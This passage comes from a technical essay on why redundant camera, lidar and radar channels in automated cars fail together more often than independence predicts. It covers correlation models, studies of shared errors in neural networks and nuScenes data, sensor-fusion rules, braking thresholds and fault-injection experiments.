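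Such a small correlation has a large effect because each channel becomes much more likely to miss a person when the other has missed her. The probability of that second miss is p + ρ(1 − p), which is close to ρ when p is small. At ρ = 0.01, the second channel misses about one in 100 of the people the first has missed, although it misses only one in 10,000 people overall. If both channels improve tenfold and the correlation stays at 0.01, joint failures become only about ten times rarer, whereas they would become 100 times rarer if the channels failed independently.

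### Why some scenes defeat both channels

Two channels can have correlated failures without any connection between them, because some scenes are harder than others. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) worked out the mathematics for software. Some safety-critical systems run several programs that separate teams have written to the same specification, in the hope that the programs will not all fail at once. Let θ(x) be the probability that a program developed in this way fails on input x. Two such programs both fail on x with probability θ(x)², and averaging over all inputs gives

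P(both fail) = E[θ²] = p² + Var(θ)

where p is the average of θ. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, and otherwise it is positive. Teams that never communicate will therefore still produce programs that fail together more often than independence predicts.

Littlewood and Miller (1989) extended the model to teams that use different methods, A and B, so that an input can be hard for one and easy for the other:

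P(both fail) = p_A p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

This covariance can be negative, in which case the programs fail together less often than independent ones would. The same equation applies to a camera and a lidar if x is a driving scene and θ is each channel's probability of missing a person in it.

Suppose each of two channels misses a person with probability 0.1 in its hardest 1 per cent of scenes and 0.0001 in all others, and that the two fail independently within any one scene. Each channel then misses about one person in 910 overall. If their failures were also independent across scenes, both would miss the same person about once in 828,000 cases. The actual rate depends on how many hard scenes the two channels share.

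| Share of each channel's hard scenes that are also hard for the other | Joint misses | Compared with the independent prediction |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1 in 10,000 | 83 times as many |
| One in 10 | 1 in 98,000 | 8.4 times as many |
| One in 100 | 1 in 828,000 | The same |
| None | 1 in 4.8 million | About a sixth |

In the top row, the correlation between the two channels' failures is only 0.09. Almost all the joint misses come from scenes that are hard for both channels, so even if both were perfect in every other scene, there would still be one joint miss in 10,000. The bottom row shows what engineers hope for when they combine sensors that work on different physical principles.

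The example assumes that the channels fail independently within each scene, which requires scenes to be defined in enough detail. A scene defined only as "night" will include people in dark coats and people half hidden behind vans. Both channels may do worse on the hidden people, so their failures would still be correlated within the scene.

### Independently written programs

Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently, using 27 programs that students at two American universities had written to the same specification. The programs processed simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on the same million inputs. The programs were very reliable individually, and six never failed. But two or more failed on 1,255 inputs, far more than independent failures would explain, and in a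 few cases as many as eight failed together.

Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later traced the failures to their causes. Some programmers had made the same logical mistake. Others had made different mistakes that led to failures on the same inputs, as Eckhardt and Lee's model predicts when certain inputs are hard for everyone. This programming exercise shows that separate development doesn't guarantee independence, but it can't be used to estimate how strongly the failures of a camera and a lidar are correlated.

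### Shared errors in neural networks

For a car, the first question is whether learned models behave in the same way. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) tested this with pairs of small networks trained to recognise either handwritten letters (the EMNIST dataset) or animals and vehicles in tiny colour photographs (CIFAR-10). The study varied whether the two networks shared the same training images, architecture and method of choosing random starting values, and repeated every combination ten times.

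Networks trained on the same images had an error correlation of 0.71 for letters and 0.73 to 0.74 for photographs. Training them on separate images lowered it to 0.57 to 0.58 for letters and 0.65 to 0.66 for photographs. Changing the starting values or the architecture made almost no difference, though the architectures differed by only one layer. The networks trained on separate images each misread about 10 per cent of the letters. If their errors were independent, two of them would both misread the same letter about 1 per cent of the time, but a correlation of 0.58 raises this to about 6 per cent.

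Ambiguous handwriting could produce such a correlation, because it would mislead any network. Gottschalk and colleagues therefore sorted the images into eight groups by the networks' combined softmax entropy, a rough measure of how difficult each image was for the networks. Even in the most uncertain group, the correlation was between 0.23 and 0.45. In the most confident groups, it was close to 1, so when one network made an error, the other almost always did too. These groups contain few errors, and wrong labels may explain some of them, since two good networks would both appear to fail on a mislabelled image. If the pattern holds for pedestrian detectors, high confidence from two networks is weak evidence that both are right.

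They also tried to remove the correlation during training by penalising each network for assigning a high probability to the other's wrong answers. A moderate penalty lowered the correlation to about 0.5 and raised the pair's combined accuracy on letters by almost one percentage point, from 93.5 per cent. A very strong penalty brought the correlation below 0.3, but largely by making the networks worse, as their average accuracy fell from 91 to about 72 per cent.

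A final experiment imitated a car with several sensors. Five networks each classified a flat image of the same three-dimensional digit, taken from a different angle. Their errors had an average correlation of about 0.24, much lower than for networks given identical images. At least one of the five was right for 97 per cent of the digits, compared with almost 100 per cent if the errors had been independent. Training the networks to make independent errors gave no useful further improvement.

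Different views of an object therefore seem to help more than different networks. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the individual networks classified only 70 to 82 per cent of the digits correctly, and a network that makes many errors of its own will share a smaller proportion of them. Flat projections of a digit also differ from one another much less than a photograph differs from a lidar's point cloud. Gottschalk and colleagues call their results preliminary and do not claim that they apply directly to cameras, lidars and radars.

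### Correlation on real driving data

Published error correlations for real driving sensors are hard to find, but the camera and lidar detection counts that Cao and colleagues collected on nuScenes are enough to calculate them. When the two sensors have different failure rates, p₁ and p₂, the formula uses p₁p₂ instead of p² and √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)) instead of p(1 − p).

| Distance from the car | Both would miss if independent (%) | Both missed (%) | Ratio | Correlation |
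|---|---|---|---|---|
| All objects | 21.3 | 31.2 | 1.5 | 0.40 |
| 0–10 m | 2.9 | 5.2 | 1.8 | 0.16 |
| 10–30 m | 13.2 | 19.7 | 1.5 | 0.29 |
| 30–50 m | 26.6 | 35.2 | 1.3 | 0.36 |
| Over 50 m | 47.9 | 58.3 | 1.2 | 0.51 |

For pedestrians at all distances, the correlation is 0.31. These figures come from real sensors on real streets and are far above 0.01. The correlation within 10 metres is less than half the overall figure. This fits the scene-difficulty model, because distance makes objects harder for both detectors to detect, and it varies little within each band. Some correlation remains in every band. Occlusion probably contributes, since Kuznietsov and colleagues found that it made all their camera and lidar detectors worse.

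As distance increases, the ratio of joint misses to the independent prediction falls, while the correlation rises. Joint misses are rarer at close range, but the ratio cannot be large when misses are frequent. Beyond 50 metres, the camera missed 77 per cent of the objects and the lidar 62 per cent, so the ratio would have been only 1.3 even if the camera had missed every object that the lidar missed.

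These results do not measure the correlation of dangerous failures on a finished vehicle. The detectors processed single frames, the scoring counted some badly placed boxes as misses, and most of the objects were not in the car's path. Misses that last long enough to cause a collision are much rarer, and their correlation could be higher or lower.

### How much test data independence saves

Companies are interested in whether sensors fail independently, partly because independence would make testing affordable. Gottschalk and colleagues estimated how much labelled data a company would need in order to show directly that its perception system is safer than a human driver. German roads had four deaths per billion kilometres in 2019, or one every 250 million. Under the estimate's most favourable assumptions, an automated car should be ten times safer, and perception errors may cause half of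 the remaining deaths, which allows one death from a perception error every 5 billion kilometres.

If the true rate were one death in 5 billion kilometres, a test of 15 billion kilometres would pass without a death only about 5 per cent of the time, so a company would need to complete that distance without a death to be 95 per cent confident that its system meets the target. With one labelled frame every 10 metres, the test would need 1.5 trillion frames. Labelling them would cost about 1.16 trillion euros, a third of Germany's economic output in 2019, if each frame took five minutes and labellers earned the German minimum wage. Under the least favourable assumptions, the test would need 23,000 trillion frames.

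Two independent channels make the task much smaller. Each can fail as often as once in about 70,700 kilometres, because the square of that rate is one in 5 billion. The table shows how many labelled frames are needed under the favourable assumptions, allowing for a stricter confidence level and a separate test set for each channel.

| What the company tests | Labelled frames |
|---|---|
| The whole system, directly | 1.5 trillion |
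| Two channels, correlation of 0.01 | 36.9 billion |
| Two channels, independent | 52.2 million |

With a correlation of 0.01, the company needs about 700 times as many frames as with independent channels.

The figure for independent channels also depends on how one counts failures. Gottschalk and colleagues used probabilities per kilometre, so two channels that fail at different points in the same kilometre count as failing together. The same calculation per 10-metre frame would require only about 5 million frames. A realistic estimate needs to account for how long failures last, since two brief, independent failures seldom overlap.

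A company that wants to use the smaller number first has to show that the correlation is low enough. It must be no larger than the failure rate of one channel, about 0.000014 in this example. If the true correlation is zero, an estimate from N observations has a standard error of about 1/√N. Ruling out a correlation above √p_tol, where p_tol is the tolerable failure rate of the whole system, therefore takes about

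N ≈ z² / p_tol

observations, where z² is between roughly 3 and 14 depending on the required confidence. Testing the whole system directly takes between 3/p_tol and 9/p_tol, so the saving disappears. The reason is intuitive. To learn how often two channels fail together, engineers have to observe for long enough that joint failures would appear, and that is what a direct test does.

This result applies to tests on a random sample of ordinary driving. In the scene-difficulty example, each channel misses one person in ten in the hard scenes. If engineers know which scenes these are, they can stage 1,000 of them on a test track. Channels that fail independently in these scenes would produce about ten joint misses, so a much larger number would indicate that their failures are correlated. Staged tests therefore make it practical to measure the correlation in scenes that engineers already recognise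 as hard. They provide no estimate for hard scenes that nobody has thought of, which can still account for most joint failures.

### Common causes on a vehicle

A common cause is one condition or defect that makes several channels fail together. Fog, for example, impairs both camera and lidar. Possenti and colleagues list mud, dirt and insects on protective covers as a problem for cameras, lidars and radars, so a truck that throws up slush could impair all three within a second.

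Bad weather can also impair perception and braking at the same time. The *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* describes the method behind BMW's first Level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. It notes that rain shortens the distance at which sensors detect obstacles and reduces the tyres' grip. If a wet road limits braking to 5 metres per second squared instead of 7, a car at 50 km/h needs 19 metres to stop instead of 14. A risk calculation that treats late detection and poor grip as independent will underestimate how often they occur together.

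The BMW framework notes that the software for both radar and lidar sometimes has trouble separating a stationary object from the background. A system that brakes only when two of its three channels report an object will not brake if radar and lidar both miss it, even if the camera detects it.

To combine measurements, the software needs an accurate calibration of each sensor's position and direction. Vibration, heat or a minor repair can shift a sensor and make its calibration wrong. An error of 2 degrees shifts the measured position of a person 40 metres away by 1.4 metres to the side, which could place her on the kerb when she is in the lane. Two sensors may both detect her correctly while the fusion software fails to match their detections to the same person. Possenti and colleagues warn that each sensor still appears healthy in this case, and that giving one sensor more weight does not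 correct the offset.

**Timing.** Measurements also have to refer to the same moment. Possenti and colleagues' fault simulation software delays camera and lidar frames by 0.1 to 0.8 seconds. A car at 50 km/h travels 5.6 metres in 0.4 seconds, so a delayed measurement can place a stationary obstacle several metres too far ahead. A frozen camera may keep sending its last good image, which can show an empty road after someone has stepped onto it. If several sensors share a faulty clock or send their data through the same overloaded computer, the fault can affect them all.

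**Training data and labels.** Channels whose models were trained on the same recordings have the same gaps. BMW's framework requires separate field datasets for its camera, lidar and radar networks for this reason. Separate data reduced the correlation in the experiments of Gottschalk and colleagues but left most of it, perhaps because two collections from similar roads tend to lack the same rare things. If a reflective costume appears once in 10 million images, there is an 82 per cent chance that two separate collections of a million images both lack it. Shared labelling rules can have a similar effect. If annotators for every dataset skip people who are more than half hidden, every model learns to ignore them.

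Possenti and colleagues also describe "synergistic" faults, in which a defect inside a sensor and a condition outside it make each other worse. For example, a small crack lets moisture into a camera, where condensation scatters the light in a changing pattern. A worn scanning mechanism combined with fog can give a lidar blind spots that move. A misaligned sensor in fog can spoil the match between camera and lidar. The results may look like ordinary clutter, so a monitor designed for single faults can miss them. Possenti and colleagues derived these combinations by reasoning from single faults. They did not observe them on the road and give no rates, so their catalogue does not show which ones matter most.

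Objects designed to avoid detection have also evaded camera and lidar at the same time, according to *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, a 2021 security paper cited in *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025).

ISO 26262 requires engineers to prevent a fault in one component from spreading to another, for instance by separating power supplies or memory. According to BMW's framework, performance insufficiencies are different because using different types of sensor can reduce the influence of a common factor such as rain but can't eliminate it.

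### The case for independent channels

Despite these common causes, some companies base their safety argument on separate channels. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), a paper from the driver-assistance company Mobileye, sets a target of one dangerous sensing mistake per billion hours. It does not assume complete independence. It assumes only that two subsystems fail together at most c times as often as independent ones would:

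P(both fail) ≤ cp²

The proposed car has three subsystems and follows the majority. It misses a danger only if at least two subsystems miss it, and since there are three possible pairs, the probability is at most 3cp². The same bound applies to "ghosts", which are reported dangers that do not exist, so the probability of either error is at most 6cp². If c is 1, each subsystem can be allowed one dangerous miss and one ghost per roughly 77,000 hours. The paper concludes that testing each subsystem takes on the order of 100,000 examples instead of a billion.

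The argument still holds if c is fairly large. If c is 100, each subsystem has to be only ten times better, with one dangerous miss in about 775,000 hours, which is difficult but far easier than one in a billion hours. The paper gives a physical reason to expect a small c. In bad weather, a camera tends to miss objects, whereas a lidar tends to report ghosts because its pulses bounce off particles in the air. The calculation treats misses and ghosts separately, and the same fog need not cause both sensors to make the same type of error.

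There are two problems with this. Fog also weakens a lidar's real echoes, so both sensors can miss the same person. And c is not a fixed property of the sensors. According to the joint failure formula,

c = 1 + ρ(1 − p) / p

so if the correlation stays the same while the channels improve, c grows. The scene-difficulty model leads to the same conclusion. When almost all failures come from shared hard scenes, c is roughly 1 divided by the proportion of scenes that are hard. It is about 100 if 1 per cent of scenes are hard and about 1,000 if 0.1 per cent are. As engineers solve the common problems, the remaining joint failures come from rarer scenes, and c rises. The ratios of 1.2 to 1.8 in the nuScenes data therefore say little about its value in a car whose channels almost never fail.

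In *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach*, Weast (2020), who worked at Intel, then the owner of Mobileye, argued for two channels that can each drive the car safely alone, one using only cameras and the other using radar and lidar. A single channel that merges all three sensors, he wrote, may not cope if mud covers the camera. He calculated that if each channel has one dangerous failure in 10,000 hours, the two will fail together once in 100 million hours. A fleet of 100 cars could demonstrate the 10,000-hour rate for one channel in a few months.

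Like the estimate per kilometre, this calculation depends on the choice of unit. It treats each hour as one trial, which assumes that a failure lasts about an hour. Shorter independent failures would overlap less often, so Weast's figure may be too pessimistic in this respect. Correlation makes joint failures more frequent. With a failure probability of 0.0001 per hour and a correlation of 0.01, the channels fail together about once in a million hours instead of once in 100 million. Weast noted that a million cars, each with one accident per million hours, would together have one accident every hour, which society might not accept.

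His division of the sensors does have advantages. Stationary objects can be difficult for both radar and lidar, but these share a channel, so the camera in the other channel remains as a check. Fog can impair both the camera and the lidar, but the second channel still has its radar. However, the second channel may not be able to drive the car safely with radar alone, because radar gives a coarse picture and its software may discard stationary objects.

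The BMW framework starts from the same kind of multiplication. In its example, three sensors miss a pedestrian 0, 1 and 2 times in 1,000 encounters, and the car brakes if at least two of them detect her. Adding the same two imaginary observations as Herd and colleagues gives failure probabilities of 1/1,002, 2/1,002 and 3/1,002. If the sensors are independent, the car fails to brake about 11 times in a million encounters. Testing the complete system would take about 100,000 successful stops to support the same estimate. If every pair of sensors had a correlation of 0.1, the car would fail between 25 and 50 times as often, depending on how often all three missed her.

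The framework assumes independence only for this first analysis. Engineers then measure performance separately for each hazardous scenario, such as a stationary vehicle that partly blocks the lane. They look for factors that affect several sensors, which in this example include the car's speed and the angle of the stationary vehicle. They put these factors into a Bayesian network, a diagram of which quantities affect which others, with a probability distribution for each. A simulation then draws random combinations of their values and calculates how often a collision results. Under the framework, engineers should keep even a weak factor if it affects several channels, because it can still raise the overall risk.

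This method applies the scene-difficulty model, and it seems a sounder basis than a general claim that the channels are independent. It replaces one correlation that engineers can hardly measure with many conditional failure rates that they can. But engineers still have to name the factors, and if they leave out a weakness that two channels share, the calculation will overstate the channels' independence.

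Some designs vary the algorithm instead of the sensor. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) proposes a primary path in which several learned models vote, and a fallback path that uses conventional, deterministic software. The fallback isn't trained on data, so it cannot share the gaps in the learned models' training data. It can still fail in the same fog as the learned models, and deterministic programs can also fail together, as they did in Knight and Leveson's experiment.

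A car that brakes when either of two channels reports a person will also brake when either reports a ghost, an object that isn't there. If each channel produces one ghost in 1,000 hours, using two causes nearly twice as many false alarms as using one. Requiring both to agree would almost eliminate independent ghosts, but the car would miss a person whenever either channel did. Weast considered ghosts mainly a comfort problem, because drivers behind should keep a safe distance. The Mobileye paper counts them as dangerous when a car brakes hard at high speed with another close behind.

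## How fusion and planning use or discard what the sensors know

The planner acts only on the description of the surroundings that fusion passes to it. If lidar and radar detect a person in a dark coat but fusion drops her, the car drives on as if she were not there. If fusion keeps her, the car can still fail because the tracker confirms her too late or the software wrongly predicts that she will stand still.

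### Fusion rules

The simplest fusion rules combine finished object lists. To compare these rules, suppose that software checks the car's path a million times, and that an object is there in 1 per cent of cases. The camera channel misses 5 per cent of these objects and reports an object in 0.1 per cent of the empty cases. The lidar and radar channels each miss 10 per cent and report an object in 1 per cent of the empty cases. These rates are illustrative, and all errors are assumed to be independent.

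| Rule | Missed objects | Needless braking |
|---|---|---|
| Camera or lidar is enough | 50 | 10,880 |
| Camera and lidar must agree | 1,450 | 10 |
| Camera has priority over lidar | 500 | 990 |
| Any one of three channels is enough | 5 | 20,671 |
| Two of three channels must agree | 190 | 119 |
| All three channels must agree | 2,305 | Fewer than 1 |

Compared with braking whenever either sensor detects an object, the camera-priority rule misses 450 more objects, all detected only by the lidar, but avoids 9,890 stops for false lidar detections. The two-of-three rule misses fewer objects and causes fewer false stops than camera priority, but it needs a third sensor. If lidar and radar tend to miss the same objects, such as stopped cars, the two-of-three rule will miss more than 190 objects.

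A single network that processes all the raw data has no fixed place in this table, because its error rates depend on its training and engineers have to measure them.

### A conflict between camera and lidar

Suppose the lidar reports an object and the camera does not. Bayes' rule gives the probability that the object exists by comparing the two ways in which this can happen. Either the object is there and the camera missed it, or the path is empty and the lidar reported a ghost:

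P(object | only lidar reports) = (0.01 × 0.05 × 0.90) / (0.01 × 0.05 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.044

The lidar's report alone would raise the probability from 1 per cent to 48 per cent. The absence of a camera report then lowers it to 4.4 per cent, because this camera rarely misses anything.

Whether to brake also depends on costs. Let C be the cost of a collision, S the cost of a needless stop and p the probability that the object exists. If the car brakes, it wastes a stop with probability 1 − p. If it drives on, it has a collision with probability p. Braking is right when

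pC > (1 − p)S, or C/S > (1 − p)/p

For p = 0.044, braking is right if a collision is more than about 22 times as bad as a needless stop. The same calculation gives a threshold for each combination of reports.

| Camera | Lidar | Probability of an object | Braking is right if a collision costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | Object | 99.9% | 0.001 needless stops |
| Object | Nothing | 49% | 1 needless stop |
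| Nothing | Object | 4.4% | 22 needless stops |
| Nothing | Nothing | 0.005% | 19,600 needless stops |

Hitting a pedestrian is far worse than 22 needless stops in a city, so the camera-priority rule makes the wrong choice in this example. But the result depends on the starting probability. If an object is in the path in only 0.01 per cent of checks, as might happen on a clear motorway, braking is justified only if a collision is more than about 2,200 times as bad as a needless stop. A needless stop is also more dangerous there, because a fast car may be following close behind. The same sensor conflict could therefore justify braking in a city street but not on a motorway, and a fixed fusion rule would respond the same way in both.

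The calculation also assumes that braking always prevents the collision and that the car has to decide immediately. In practice the car can wait for more frames. If each frame were independent evidence, a second lidar-only report would raise the probability to 17 per cent and a third to 48 per cent. But consecutive frames share most of their causes of error, so the real increase is smaller.

### Error rates that depend on conditions

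The camera's 5 per cent miss rate is an average, and the rate may be much higher for people in dark coats on unlit streets. If the camera misses half of the people in such conditions, its failure to report someone is much weaker evidence that no one is there. The probability that an object is present after a lidar-only report then rises from 4.4 to 31 per cent, and the threshold falls from 22 needless stops to about two. A fusion rule that uses the average miss rate at night gives the camera too much weight.

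In *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025) propose a way to adjust such estimates while the car is driving. They studied a driverless parking system that applies an emergency brake when its object detector finds an obstacle within a critical distance. They used a fault tree to trace the causes of a hazard, a collision with a pedestrian, to measurable conditions such as rain, fog and illumination. They then combined these conditions with uncertainty about the model and its data in a Bayesian network. During operation, the network uses the measured conditions to estimate how likely the detector is to work correctly, together with a variance.

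They also used decision trees to learn the limits of the operational design domain from simulation records. One of the learned rules, as printed, seems reversed. It places heavy rain with visibility below about 2.6 kilometres inside the permitted domain, and the same rain with better visibility outside it. This may be an error in how the paper encodes fog, but it shows why engineers should check learned limits before using them in a car.

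### Fusion inside a network

In many current systems, fusion is part of the learned model. Ji, Yang and Zhang (2025) distinguish three types in *DepthFusion*. Early fusion adds image information to each lidar point before the network detects objects. Intermediate fusion combines features, which are the numbers that a camera network and a lidar network each compute from their own input. Late fusion combines the object boxes that separate detectors output. Early fusion is sensitive to misalignment between the sensors, while late fusion leaves little opportunity to use one sensor's data to interpret the other's.

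Early and intermediate fusion do not produce a separate object list for each sensor. If the network learns to rely on lidar and gives little weight to a pedestrian in the image, a monitor will find no record of the conflict. To run the cross-checks that Antonante and colleagues describe, engineers have to add single-sensor detectors.

The weights matter most at long range, where lidar points are scarce. In a small sample of nuScenes, Ji and colleagues counted an average of 164 lidar points per object within 10 metres but fewer than one between 30 and 50 metres. They therefore built a detector that weights image features by distance. For pedestrians more than 30 metres away, its average precision was 74.7, against 53.9 for BEVFusion, an established fusion network. Both used camera images and lidar points, and the new detector had the smaller image network, so much of what BEVFusion missed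 was available in its input.

Ji and colleagues also tested their detector on nuScenes-C, which adds 27 kinds of artificial corruption to nuScenes at five levels of severity. The table gives the mean average precision of the detector's smallest version, on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Type of corruption | Mean average precision | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.8 | |
| Weather | 67.5 | 2.3 |
| Objects | 67.1 | 2.6 |
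| Sensors | 62.9 | 6.9 |
| Alignment between sensors | 62.4 | 7.4 |
| Motion | 47.5 | 22.2 |

Motion corruption, which includes blurred images, lowered the detector's score by almost a third. Across all corruptions, the detector lost 6.7 points on average and BEVFusion lost 7.4, so the adjustable weights made the detector only slightly more robust. The score averages over ten types of object at all distances, so neither figure measures how often a car would fail to brake.

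### From the object list to the brakes

Once an object is on the fused list, the tracker has to confirm it. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), and its tracker requires three matching frames in a row. At 10 frames per second, confirmation takes 0.3 seconds, during which the car covers 6 metres. With firm braking at 7 metres per second squared, it needs another 29 metres to stop.

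An unreliable detector lengthens the wait considerably. If it finds the object in each frame with probability q, independently of other frames, the average number of frames needed for three detections in a row is

(1 − q³) / ((1 − q) × q³)

For q = 0.8 this is 4.8 frames, and for q = 0.5 it is 14. Fourteen frames take 1.4 seconds, in which a car moving at 20 metres per second travels 28 metres. If the detector finds a person in only half of the frames, the car can therefore cover most of the available distance before the planner receives a confirmed track. *Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) describes a simulated collision of this kind, in which Baidu's Apollo software was driving the car. Apollo detected a pedestrian only intermittently until about half a second before the car hit him, and the car braked too late to avoid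 the collision.

An object's predicted path depends on its class, so if the class is uncertain, the path is too. Suppose something upright stands 3 metres from the edge of the lane. A pedestrian walking at 1.5 metres per second could reach the lane in 2 seconds, a cyclist moving at 5 metres per second could reach it in 0.6 seconds, and a signpost would stay where it is. If the detector gives "signpost" a score of 0.45 and "pedestrian" a score of 0.40, and fusion passes on only the class with the highest score, the planner will treat the object as stationary. Passing on both scores would let the planner slow down in case the object is a pedestrian.

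A calibration error can make fusion software treat one object as two. The 2-degree error described earlier shifts the measured position of a person 40 metres away by 1.4 metres to the side. If the software matches only detections that lie within a metre of each other, it treats the camera's detection and the lidar's detection as different people. The planner then receives two people if the software accepts a detection from either sensor, and none if it requires the sensors to agree, even though both detected her. The sideways error shrinks as the car approaches, but it drops below a metre only at 29 metres, which is the car's braking distance at 20 metres per second.

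### The uncertainty interaction problem

These effects may each be tolerable alone but dangerous in combination. Software engineers use the term *uncertainty interaction problem* for cases where the combined effect of several uncertainties cannot be predicted from their separate effects.

Suppose the car first detects a person 40 metres ahead while travelling at 20 metres per second. Braking takes 28.6 metres, which leaves 11.4 metres to spare. The tracker takes 0.3 seconds to confirm a detection, and an overloaded computer can deliver sensor data 0.3 seconds late. The car travels 6 metres during each delay, so it stops in time if only one occurs. With both, it needs 40.6 metres and hits the person at about 10 km/h. An engineer who tested each delay separately would have found no collision.

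Components also interact when one changes how another responds to uncertainty. If glare lowers the detector's scores, a fusion rule may give more weight to the lidar. This is sensible if the lidar is working well, but when the glare comes from low sun after rain, the lidar's cover may also be dirty from spray.

Khan, Beena and colleagues (2026) surveyed 186 studies of systems in which software controls physical equipment in *Uncertainty in Cyber-Physical Systems*. They divide these systems into perception, communication, computation, control and actuation, and describe how uncertainty at one stage passes to later ones. They note that existing studies often focus on a single layer or type of uncertainty. Tests that corrupt one input at a time, such as those on nuScenes-C, have the same limitation.

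### Injecting errors and measuring how the car drives

Researchers can find out which perception errors matter by inserting them deliberately and observing the vehicle. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) examined what happens when the vehicle ahead temporarily disappears from the perception output. In highway driving, gaps longer than 0.4 seconds consistently delayed emergency braking and led to collisions in 27.3 per cent of runs. Braking began 0.6 seconds late on average, and the shortest time to collision fell from 1.9 to 0.7 seconds.

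The collisions happened after the vehicle ahead reappeared. The controller treated it as a new object, although the car had been following it moments before. In Madala and Do's terms, this is an unknown known for the car. Continuing to track the vehicle through a short gap in detection might have prevented some of these collisions. There were fewer collisions in stop-and-go traffic, but the car came within a metre of the vehicle ahead in 34.6 per cent of runs, compared with 2.3 per cent without the errors.

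The most extensive of these experiments is *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, which analysed 18,356 simulated crossings of a junction without traffic lights. A "hallucination" here is any false description that perception passes to control, including one that leaves out a real vehicle. The control software looks for gaps in the cross traffic and adjusts the car's speed to pass through one. No errors were injected in 8,695 of the runs, but all of them had ordinary sensor uncertainty.

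Without injected errors, about 1 per cent of runs ended in a collision, and the smallest distance to another vehicle averaged 8.62 metres. The table gives each error's odds ratio, which is the factor by which it multiplied the odds of a collision, and how much it reduced that distance on average.

| Injected error | Odds ratio for a collision | Reduction in smallest distance (m) |
|---|---|---|
| A vehicle disappears | 5.2 | 1.42 |
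| Part of the field of view goes blind | 4.9 | 1.85 |
| Positions rotate around the car | 2.5 | 1.72 |
| A phantom vehicle appears | 2.2 | 1.60 |
| Information arrives late | 1.8 | 1.11 |
| Positions shift in a straight line | 1.5 (not statistically significant) | 1.52 |

Missing a vehicle was the most dangerous error, but detecting vehicles that weren't there also more than doubled the odds of a collision. At a junction, a nonexistent car can make the software reject a safe gap and choose a worse one. *HALO* (2025), a safety architecture for autonomous racing cars, treats false detections as a hazard because a car trying to avoid a nonexistent obstacle may behave erratically. Counting a false alarm only as lost time would miss the danger in both cases.

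The effect of an error depended on its direction and on which vehicle it concerned. Rotating all positions 25 degrees to the right raised the odds of a collision by a factor of 7.2, while rotating them equally far to the left had no significant effect. Errors concerning the first vehicle on the cross street raised the odds sixfold, but errors concerning the third lowered them to about a quarter of the baseline. According to the study, these differences come from the layout of this particular junction and its traffic, so the ranking in the table may not hold elsewhere.

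The distance results are harder to interpret, because the effect did not grow with the error rate. The smallest distance was 1.62 metres shorter when errors occurred with a probability of 1 per cent, and 1.52 metres shorter at 25 per cent. If the injected errors caused the reduction, more frequent errors should have had a much larger effect, so the runs with and without injection may have differed in some other way as well. The collision results do follow the expected pattern. Collisions did not increase significantly at 1 or 5 per cent, and at 50 per cent the odds of a collision were 8.5 times the baseline.

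### Which uncertainties change the decision

Some conflicts between sensors, such as one over a parked truck in a side street, make no difference to how the car should drive. Decision theory measures how much a conflict matters with the *value of information*, the amount by which knowing the true situation would reduce the expected cost:

value of information = min over a of E[cost(a, s)] − E[min over a of cost(a, s)]

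Here a is an action, s is the true situation, and E is the average over possible situations. The first term is the cost of the best single action when the car does not know s. The second is the average cost if the car could learn s before choosing.

In the conflict between camera and lidar, suppose a collision is as bad as 100 needless stops. Braking has an expected loss of 0.96 needless stops and driving on has an expected loss of 4.4, so the car should brake. If the car could determine whether the object existed, it could avoid both needless stops and collisions, so this information is worth 0.96 needless stops. For the truck in the side street, the best action is the same in both situations, so the information is worth nothing, however uncertain the detectors' outputs are.

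*Not All Uncertainty Matters* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to a car that can ask a large model in the cloud for help. The large model is better at recognising unusual objects but takes time to answer. The car's software builds several plausible versions of the scene, which differ in what an uncertain object is and where it is. It then simulates a plan for each version and compares the plans on measures that include travel time, path length, smoothness and collision risk. From this it estimates the "expected planning gain", which is how much the plan would improve if the car resolved the uncertainty. The car contacts the cloud only if the gain justifies the delay, and its own planner remains in control.

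In the CARLA driving simulator, this method made half as many unnecessary cloud requests as a method that sends requests at fixed intervals. It also raised the rate of successful trips by more than 6 per cent and shortened trips among moving obstacles by up to 26.2 per cent. Fixed intervals are a weak baseline, because they ignore the scene. The method also depends on the scenes it constructs. If no sensor reports a person and no constructed scene contains one, the estimated gain from looking more closely is zero.

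### Slowing down and stopping

Slowing down is often the least disruptive response to an unresolved conflict. Braking at 7 metres per second squared, a car needs 29 metres to stop from 20 metres per second, but only 16 metres from 15 metres per second. A slower car also collects more frames before it reaches the disputed object. If easing off is a tenth as disruptive as a needless stop and gives the car enough time to avoid the collision, the threshold in the worked conflict falls from 22 needless stops to about two. In stationary traffic or at low speed, easing off may cause almost no disruption.

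If the car can no longer drive safely at all, it has to reach a minimal-risk condition, usually a standstill in the safest place it can get to. Stopping in the lane requires the least from the sensors but leaves the car exposed to traffic from behind. Pulling over to the shoulder avoids that traffic, but the car has to check the next lane and the shoulder with sensors that may be impaired. Braking gently from 20 metres per second, at 2.5 metres per second squared, takes 8 seconds and 80 metres. A car that has lost its forward perception may be unable to detect whether those 80 metres are clear, so engineers have to plan for this manoeuvre before the failure occurs.

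### A separate collision check

A car can also carry a simple check that does not depend on the learned models. In *Perception Simplex*, Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022) add such a check to Apollo. In all four fatal crashes for which they found public investigation reports, the driving software had failed to detect an obstacle or had disregarded it. Their check addresses only this kind of failure. It uses lidar to determine whether something solid is in the way but does not identify it, because a car can avoid an obstacle without knowing what it is.

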